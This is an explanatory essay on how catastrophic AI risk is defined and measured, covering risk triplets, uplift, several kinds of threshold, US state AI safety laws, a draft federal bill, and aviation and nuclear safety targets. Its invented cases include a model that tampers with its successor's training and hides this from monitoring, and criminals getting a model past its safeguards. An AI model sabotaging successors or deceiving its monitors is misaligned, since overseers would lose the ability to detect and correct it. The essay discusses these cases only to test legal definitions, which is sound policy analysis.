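# Defining and Measuring Catastrophic AI Risk: Scenarios, Thresholds and Safety Cases

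## From a vague warning to a testable claim

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an advanced artificial intelligence system will cause very large damage, or help someone else to cause it. Discussion of this risk centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives as examples cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons, and loss of control of the systems. Many warnings about such events are too vague to test. Risk analysis, which owes much to nuclear engineering, offers a way to make them more precise. According to *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025), a qualitative assessment generally ends by describing a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk, whereas a quantitative one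 gives the probability and consequences of each way a system can fail.

### What is missing from the warning

The main problem with the warning "AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack" is that its vagueness makes it hard to dispute. "Could" fits any probability above zero, so even a long period without an attack would not prove the warning wrong. "Enable" might mean anything from running the whole operation to correcting the grammar in a fraudulent email. "Catastrophic" gives no unit for measuring the harm, such as deaths or dollars.

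The gaps are easier to see in an invented case. A criminal group wants to shut down a payments network that carries most of one country's card purchases and bank transfers, then demand money to restore it. The group has access to a new frontier model. Before the model's release, someone at the company that built it wrote in a memo that it could enable a catastrophic attack on the network. A colleague deciding whether to release the model would have needed to know much more.

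It matters who is attacking, because a state intelligence service might succeed without any AI and a pair of teenagers might fail even with the best model available. The group in the example falls between these two. The route also matters. The attackers would have to get into the operator's systems, reach the part that settles payments, stop it, and keep it stopped while staff work to restore it. A model might help greatly with one step and be useless for another, and the attack fails if any step fails.

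The claim needs to specify the unit and amount of damage, because a month in which nobody receives wages is much worse than an afternoon of declined cards. It also needs a period, since the chance of at least one successful attack is higher over ten years than over one. Finally, it needs a baseline, which is easy to forget. Criminals already attack payment companies, so the release decision depends on the difference this model makes. That difference depends on whether the baseline is a world with no AI or, more realistically, one in which the group can use last year's models.

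The memo could be tested with a trial in which people of the group's skill attempt the steps on a replica of the network, some with the model and some without. If the two sets of people do equally well, that would count against the memo. So would a drill showing that the operator can restore payments before the losses become large. A year without an attack would be weak evidence if the author thinks an attack unlikely in any one year, because the author and a sceptic would then both expect a quiet year.

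With answers to these questions, the author could write something like this:

> Within T months of this model's release, a criminal group of stated size and skill will use AI to halt the payments network for more than D days and cause losses above X. The probability of such an attack is p if the group has this model, and q if it has only the tools already available.

The letters still need values, and some will be hard to find, but each stands for something a person could count or estimate. The rewritten memo contains operational definitions, which specify what someone would have to observe or measure for a term to apply.

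### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the later work on risk, including recent work on AI, relies on a definition from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin by separating risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source will cause damage. In their example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one, though the ocean is the same. In the payments case, the hazard is the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The harm is the money lost, plus any injuries or deaths that follow if, say, pharmacies cannot take payment. Safeguards such as the developer's monitoring of accounts and the operator's backup systems reduce the risk, as the liner does.

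The distinction matters in practice because most published assessments of AI measure the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a test score can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace one. A high score on hacking exercises does not indicate how many people want to attack a payments network or how long the repairs would take.

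To ask about a risk, on Kaplan and Garrick's account, is to ask three questions at once: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. An answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, fills one in for a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences that include $100,000 of damage, two injuries and some embarrassment. A full analysis lists every scenario the analysts can think of, and the risk is the whole list:

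R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Losing one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both equal one expected death, but few governments would treat them alike. This matters for catastrophes, which are large by definition and which most analysts expect to be rare.

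In place of the product they offer a curve. Sort the scenarios from least to greatest damage, and for each one add its probability to the probabilities of everything worse:

Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N

The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum counts some events twice. Plotting the sums against damage shows the probability of losing at least a given amount. A fuller version of the definition adds the analysts' uncertainty about how often each scenario would occur. The analysts then draw a family of curves, which might show, for example, that they are 90% confident that losses above X occur at no more than a certain rate.

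Nobody can list every scenario. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, feared accidents that its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick grant the point and answer it in two ways. First, the analysis of every option is incomplete, including the option of building no reactors, so incompleteness alone is no reason to choose one over another. Second, analysts can add an "other" category to the list and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

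The "other" category works less well for AI. A reactor changes little for years, and similar plants add to the operating record. A frontier model may have a successor with new abilities within months, so the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one.

There is also no long record of past attacks from which to calculate a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They define the probability scale with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. An analyst can then put a number on an event that has never happened, but the number depends on what the analyst knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't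 know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They argue that two rational people with the same evidence should agree. But a developer with a model's full test results and an outsider with the press release have different evidence, so an estimate is of little use to others unless the evidence comes with it.

### Uplift

The difference between the two probabilities in the rewritten memo, p − q, is the uplift, or the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. Koessler and colleagues use the same idea in an example limit, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage may rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

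Kaplan advises analysts to begin by writing down the "as planned" scenario, in which nothing goes wrong. For uplift, the starting point is a world in which some attacks succeed without the new model. Analysts therefore have to estimate the risk twice, with and without the model, and an error in q distorts the answer as much as an error in p. They can report the result accurately as a difference or a ratio, but a reader who sees only one will probably get the wrong idea. For example, a model that raises a chance from one in a million to ten in a million multiplies it by ten but adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

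Some developers ask the stricter question of whether the model could "uniquely" enable a scenario. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that use this term, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records both "uplift" and "uniquely" in company frameworks. The two terms are not equivalent. Suppose the payments group has a slim chance of success without the model, at great expense, and a good chance with it. The uplift is large, but the model does not uniquely enable the scenario because the group could succeed without it.

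### Four kinds of threshold

According to Kaplan, a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis spent four years trying to define "risk" and then gave up. He attributes half the problems in the world to people using the same words with different meanings. "Threshold" could cause the same confusion, since writers on AI use it for limits on at least four different quantities.

A harm threshold is the amount of damage above which an event counts as catastrophic. The state law on frontier AI developers archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets one at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that someone will accept. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing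 should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A proxy threshold is a limit on an easily measured quantity that stands in for capability or risk. SB 53 also uses a proxy threshold, since it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

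The payments network could have all four:

| Threshold | Form for the payments network | What somebody must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Losses above X count as a catastrophe | What an attack would cost |
| Risk | The probability of losses above X within T months must stay below a limit | How likely such an attack is |
| Capability | A model that can complete the attack on a replica network needs stronger safeguards before release | What the model can do in a test |
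| Proxy | Any model with training compute above a set amount gets a closer examination | How much computing the developer used |

On Kaplan and Garrick's curve, the harm threshold is a point on the horizontal axis, and the risk threshold is the maximum height allowed for the curve at that point. The graph doesn't show capability or training compute. Linking them to risk requires arguing that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. Either argument can fail, because a small model may turn out to have a dangerous skill, and a very capable model may pose little risk if few people are willing to use it for an attack and its operator is well prepared.

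Koessler and colleagues nonetheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds, and compute only as a first filter. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how much weight to give compute, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The terms are still used inconsistently. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" to mean limits on model capabilities.

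### Promises and laws

These distinctions began to matter in practice in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. According to the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, though the text does not specify whether outsiders or insiders should be able to do this. A company that cannot keep the risk below its threshold must not develop or deploy the model. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks, according to the *International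 AI Safety Report* (2025). Legislators have since made part of the promise mandatory. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

A company can publish its thresholds without making a testable claim. The Seoul text lets each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", and the Californian law requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds but does not set them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets providers choose how much risk to accept, but it is stricter about how they specify it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must set measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot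 adjust their tolerance just before a release.

### From harm to argument

A developer that took such a duty seriously would start by deciding how much loss, in what unit, would make an attack on the payments network a catastrophe. It would then describe a scenario that runs step by step from the model's skills to that loss, and estimate its probability and size. The estimate can guide a decision only once somebody has set a limit to compare it with. Since nobody can directly observe the probability of a rare attack, the developer also needs a test that bears on the limit. The results then go into a safety case, the safety engineers' term for an argument that the model is safe enough to release. A mistake at any step undermines the steps that depend on it. For example, if the developer carefully tests a skill that the attackers would never need, the result supports no conclusion about the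 payments network, however well the model does.

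## How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Published definitions of a catastrophe vary widely, so the developer in the payments example cannot simply look up a figure. In three American states, an event that seriously injures 51 people can qualify. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an academic collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, would count 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion. It leaves the range in between open. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

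Much of the gap exists because the definitions serve different purposes. Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to define a field of research on dangers to humanity as a whole. OpenAI was choosing which risks deserve its strictest safeguards. The states were deciding what companies must disclose, and a state's emergency office would want to know about events far smaller than a pandemic.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives no number for catastrophic harm. According to a footnote, "catastrophic risk" has its "plain meaning" and covers the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. The policy's one yardstick is for novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic is concerned with consequences at least comparable to those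 of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. This is much closer to the academics' thresholds than to the states'.

### The states' definition, clause by clause

California's SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover any "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills had the same dollar threshold but a higher one for people. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 puts it at more than 100 people, and MultiState's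 *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the original RAISE Act required 100 serious injuries.

Passing the number is not enough. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
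- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If the criminals direct the model at every step of the attack on the payments network, a human is supervising it. The oversight condition then seems, oddly, to exclude the attack from the definition, however much it costs. A prosecutor might argue that the model evaded its developer's control once the criminals had talked it past its safeguards, but that clause covers evasion by the model, and here it was the criminals who got around the safeguards.

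The words "materially contribute" set a fairly low bar for causation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts them with the original RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Neither test measures uplift. A model that wrote half of the payments group's tools would have contributed materially to the attack, even if the group could have bought equally good tools from other criminals and been about as likely to succeed.

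One of the exclusions does set a baseline. Information that a model provides does not count if the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI that these laws cover. The baseline is therefore what people can find through sources such as libraries and search engines, and a developer cannot excuse a new model because last year's model gave the same answers. Otherwise, developers could excuse each release as adding only a little to the one before, even as the total increase grew. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for novel weapons, comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do in a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model's value lies in putting scattered public facts together and correcting the user's mistakes, because a library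 would not contain that advice even if it contained each fact.

The restriction to a single incident also came late. An earlier version of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Under that wording, a model that stole $2.4 billion over a year by taking $40 million from each of 60 banks would clearly have passed the threshold. Under the present wording, the outcome depends on whether a court treats the thefts as one incident or 60, and the law does not define "incident".

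The state laws count losses of tangible or intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. This leaves some financial harm hard to classify. When a payments network stops, much of the damage is lost sales. If a restaurant cannot take cards for a week, lawyers could dispute whether its lost income is a loss of property. OpenAI's term "economic damage" avoids this problem, though its threshold is hundreds of times higher. The state laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

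The three laws set a threshold for harm, but none specifies how probable that harm must be for the risk to be "material". Two developers could therefore agree that an attack would cost $2 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, yet disagree about whether they face a catastrophic risk. The harm threshold is unlikely to change soon. California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the state's law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

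### Three invented incidents

Three cases, with illustrative numbers, show how much these details matter. In the first, the criminal group directs a frontier model throughout its attack, halts the payments network for ten days and causes $3 billion in losses, mostly from lost trade. In the second, a small group gets expert-level help from a model and releases a disease that kills 6,000 people. In the third, a model deployed inside the company that built it tampers with the training of its successor and hides this from the company's monitoring. Staff find out a year later, with nobody hurt and no property missing.

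The laws define a risk, not an event, so the verdicts below are only about whether the outcome is the kind each definition describes.

| Definition | Payments attack | Outbreak | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: more than 50 people or $1 billion | Probably not, because people supervised the model | Yes | No, but the developer may have to report it |
| OpenAI: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes | No |
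| Bostrom and Ćirković: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: plain meaning | Probably not | Unclear | Possibly, if nobody can undo the damage |

The payments attack does three times the damage that the state laws require, but it probably still doesn't qualify as a catastrophe under them. If the criminals had given the model one order and then left it unsupervised, the attack would have met the oversight condition, and the remaining dispute would be about property.

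The outbreak is hard to classify without a numerical threshold. Six thousand deaths are far fewer than COVID-19 caused, but Anthropic uses that comparison only for novel weapons. For known ones, its policy refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and leaves "catastrophic" undefined, so readers must rely on the word's ordinary meaning. An undefined term does prevent people from escaping it on a technicality, such as who was supervising the model. But if two reviewers disagreed about whether the outbreak was a catastrophe, neither could show that the other was wrong. The memo about the payments network had the same problem.

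### What the state laws require

The definition matters because developers' legal duties depend on it. All three laws apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

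| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | Amendments on March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

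AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the New York signing date, and a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft gives the Illinois penalties. The later start for the Illinois framework appears in the engrossed bill, an intermediate version of the text. In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state.

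Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and a developer can comply fully even if its framework allows a good deal of risk.

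The deadlines apply to a "critical safety incident", which includes any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. If the payments attack falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk because the criminals supervised the model, the developer has no duty to report it as such a harm. The penalties are also small compared with the harms. California's maximum is a thousandth of the damage that makes an event catastrophic, although it applies to failures to publish, report or follow the framework, and does not affect liability under other laws.

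None of these laws lets a state block a release because the model is too dangerous. The original RAISE Act would have banned a developer from releasing a model that it had found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but the amended act contains no such ban.

### The same numbers in a federal draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the federal government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. To block a model, the Commerce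 Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a "blocking order", and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The halt would last 45 days, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

AI safety advocates objected to how much the government would have to prove. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. *Rogue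 AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (Novara Media, 2026) reports that officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calling the test an "absurdly high bar".

Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Another complaint was that Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, which cover most of the duties in the table above. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would override these laws too, but Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft would never allow the Commerce Department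 to set standards for a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and that the government would keep its other tools. He conceded that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds, and said the company would revise the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough". He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, since people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what is in it.

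Cimino is right about where the numbers came from, but California uses them to decide what a company must write about. Setting that threshold somewhat too high leaves some risks undescribed, whereas setting the threshold for a blocking order too high leaves a dangerous model in use. Requiring the harm to be "imminent" makes this worse, because the danger from the outbreak might become imminent only once the group had its pathogen, when blocking the model would achieve little. A reasonable argument for making such orders difficult is that a hostile administration could use them to punish a company it disliked, and Hashim thinks Anthropic had that fear in mind. But court review already offers some protection against abuse, without requiring officials to wait until the harm is close.

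### Harms that a count misses

The sabotage case fails every test that depends on counting harm, but it could matter more than the other two. A model that shapes its successor may pass a flaw on to a more capable system with more access, and people may no longer be able to correct the flaw by the time it kills anyone. The damage in the first year is a higher chance of a later catastrophe, which definitions based on deaths or dollars do not measure.

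A threshold is also hard to apply to slow harms. Suppose governments and companies hand over decisions to AI systems year after year, until they can no longer take back control. There may be no single incident and no deaths, and nobody could say on which day to start counting. A law with one threshold also treats 51 deaths and human extinction alike, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's curve would separate them.

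Anthropic's policy describes the harm from sabotage as "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the damage is a rise in the probability of another scenario. This fits the case better than the number of deaths, but someone has to estimate the odds before and after the sabotage, and the policy does not say how large a rise is substantial. It also observes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, so nobody could identify the worst cases. In the invented case, the staff did notice and may be able to retrain the successor.

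The state laws require developers to report certain observable events. One is a loss of control that causes even one death or injury. Another is a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, even if no one is hurt. An investigator could look for such deception in the company's logs. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk is defined using the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that its model's deception did not make harm on that scale more likely.

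Dropping that condition would make the clause easier to apply, but it would also lead to more reports about trivial deceptions. That seems acceptable for a duty that only requires a company to tell the state what happened. Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would help with harms that build up over many incidents, though only if they end in deaths or lost property. Anthropic's draft bill may also be useful here. Despite his criticism, Hashim considers its provisions on containment failures and on automated AI research an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

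### A threshold for the payments network

An attack on the payments network does sudden, mostly financial harm, so counting the losses works well enough. The harm threshold for this scenario, the X in the rewritten memo, is $1 billion in losses from one incident. The figure is illustrative, although it matches the one in the state laws.

The losses include stolen money that nobody recovers, any ransom, repair costs, and income that businesses lose and do not make up later. They exclude late wages and falls in share prices. All losses that follow from a single intrusion into the operator's systems count as one incident, even if the network goes down twice. They count whether or not a human supervised the model, because businesses lose the same income either way. In the hypothetical attack, losses ran at about $300 million a day, so the total would have passed the threshold on the fourth day.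 Restoring payments within three days would have kept losses below the threshold, even though the attack succeeded.

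## How aviation and nuclear power set safety targets

A harm threshold of $1 billion leaves open how likely such a loss may be before somebody has to act. For more than half a century, aviation and nuclear regulators have paired a stated harm with a maximum acceptable probability. Their best-known figure, which Koessler and colleagues cite in their work on AI, allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on an airliner. That figure is based mostly on assumptions rather than measurements.

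### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, expects manufacturers to list the failure conditions of each system and sort them by severity. A failure condition is the resulting state of the airplane, such as the loss of all flight instruments, whichever part caused it. The worse the condition, the rarer it must be. These are the classes in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which engineers know as AC 25.1309:

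| Class | Effect on passengers | Must be | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

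"Multiple" means two or more, so the FAA's catastrophe is much smaller than any of the AI catastrophes in the previous section.

The bottom figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They reached it in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, so all such failures together should stay below 10⁻⁷.
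3. Adding up every hazard on an airplane was impractical. The regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Only the first step was based on an accident record. If an airliner had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each just within the limit, system failures alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes combined did in the 1960s. With 100 conditions exactly at the limit, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours would have about a 6% chance of suffering any given condition and should expect six catastrophic failures in total. In practice, designs have to fail less often than the limit allows.

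The FAA applies a second rule alongside its one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. Engineers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and that failure must not be catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies mainly to combinations of failures. A manufacturer that meets the limit may still fail certification if experience suggests that the catastrophic condition can occur. The FAA also warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. In the federal rule on propellers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, regulators concede that at such low probabilities "absolute proof is not possible" and engineers must rely on judgment, experience and sound design.

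The Concorde arithmetic can be applied to the payments network, but the result would be hard to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that such networks suffer a loss above $1 billion once in 20 years, that the government allows AI to raise that rate by a tenth, and that criminals can choose among ten capable models. Split equally, the allowance gives each model a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing such a loss. But no accident record supports the 20-year figure, and the shares are not separate, because criminals will choose whichever model helps them most. If one developer exceeds its share, the other nine staying within theirs does little to compensate.

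### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Nuclear regulators at first made no such calculations, because reactors had too short an operating history. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a limit that would require them. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Farmer measured an accident by how much radioactive iodine it would release and proposed an acceptable frequency for each size of release. On a graph of frequency against consequence, his limit is a line sloping downwards, and any accident above it is too likely for its size.

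Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows the combined probability of all accidents of at least a given size, whereas Farmer's line is applied to accidents one at a time. An analyst could therefore bring an unacceptable accident under the line by splitting it into ten variants, each a tenth as likely. American guidance for new kinds of reactor still uses such a line, but analysts must group similar accident sequences into families before plotting them and check their combined risk separately.

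Farmer's proposal required accident frequencies that nobody could yet calculate. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, supplied a method. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team that examined two American plants. The team used fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into accidents. From failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, they calculated that the probability of a core melting was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary put the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident that killed 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as for meteorites.

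Critics attacked the comparison and the confidence behind it. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. Failures with a shared cause were particularly hard to account for. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables serving several safety systems. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

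Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error as greater risks than the large pipe break that regulators focused on at the time. So the study was useful for finding weak points, even though its headline probability deserved little trust.

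### From 0.1% to a working limit

Three Mile Island also led the NRC to define how safe a reactor should be. Its 1986 policy, still unchanged, compares the risk from a plant with risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Guidance for new designs translates these goals into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

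An engineer choosing a pump cannot do much with 5 in 10 million. The NRC's staff therefore worked back from the public's risk to events inside the plant:

- Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- If the core is damaged, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten.
- A large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate should then happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

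The last figure meets the goal for prompt deaths if such a release would kill no more than one in 20 people living within a mile, because 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 5 in 10 million.

The 1986 policy proposed an earlier proxy, a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of a "large release", but did not define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it, found that every candidate definition made the limit far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and gave up in 1993. Proxy thresholds for AI could fail in the same way, since nobody has worked out how much harm a given amount of training compute corresponds to.

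The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether its regulations are adequate as a whole. In 1990 it rejected using the numbers in those goals as licensing standards because the estimates were too uncertain. Writers on AI sometimes make these limits sound firmer than they are. For example, Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release as levels that American operators must show they meet.

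The payments attack would fall outside the American nuclear safety goals for two reasons. The goals limit deaths, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the NRC chose not to develop a parallel goal for property damage. They also exclude sabotage, and misuse of an AI model is more like sabotage than equipment failure. When the commission excluded sabotage in 1983, it explained that there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases" and promised to keep the risk very low by other means.

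### What Britain will tolerate

British regulators put more weight on a duty to keep improving. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, first set out its approach to nuclear risk in HSE's 1988 document on tolerability, after a public inquiry recommended that it do so. The later HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extends the approach to other hazards. It divides an individual's yearly risk of death into three bands:

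| Band | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Regulators usually ask for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

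HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from the duty in the middle band to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Traditionally, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a developer could halve the chance of the payments attack by delaying a release for a week, ALARP would probably require the delay, even if the model already met a numerical limit.

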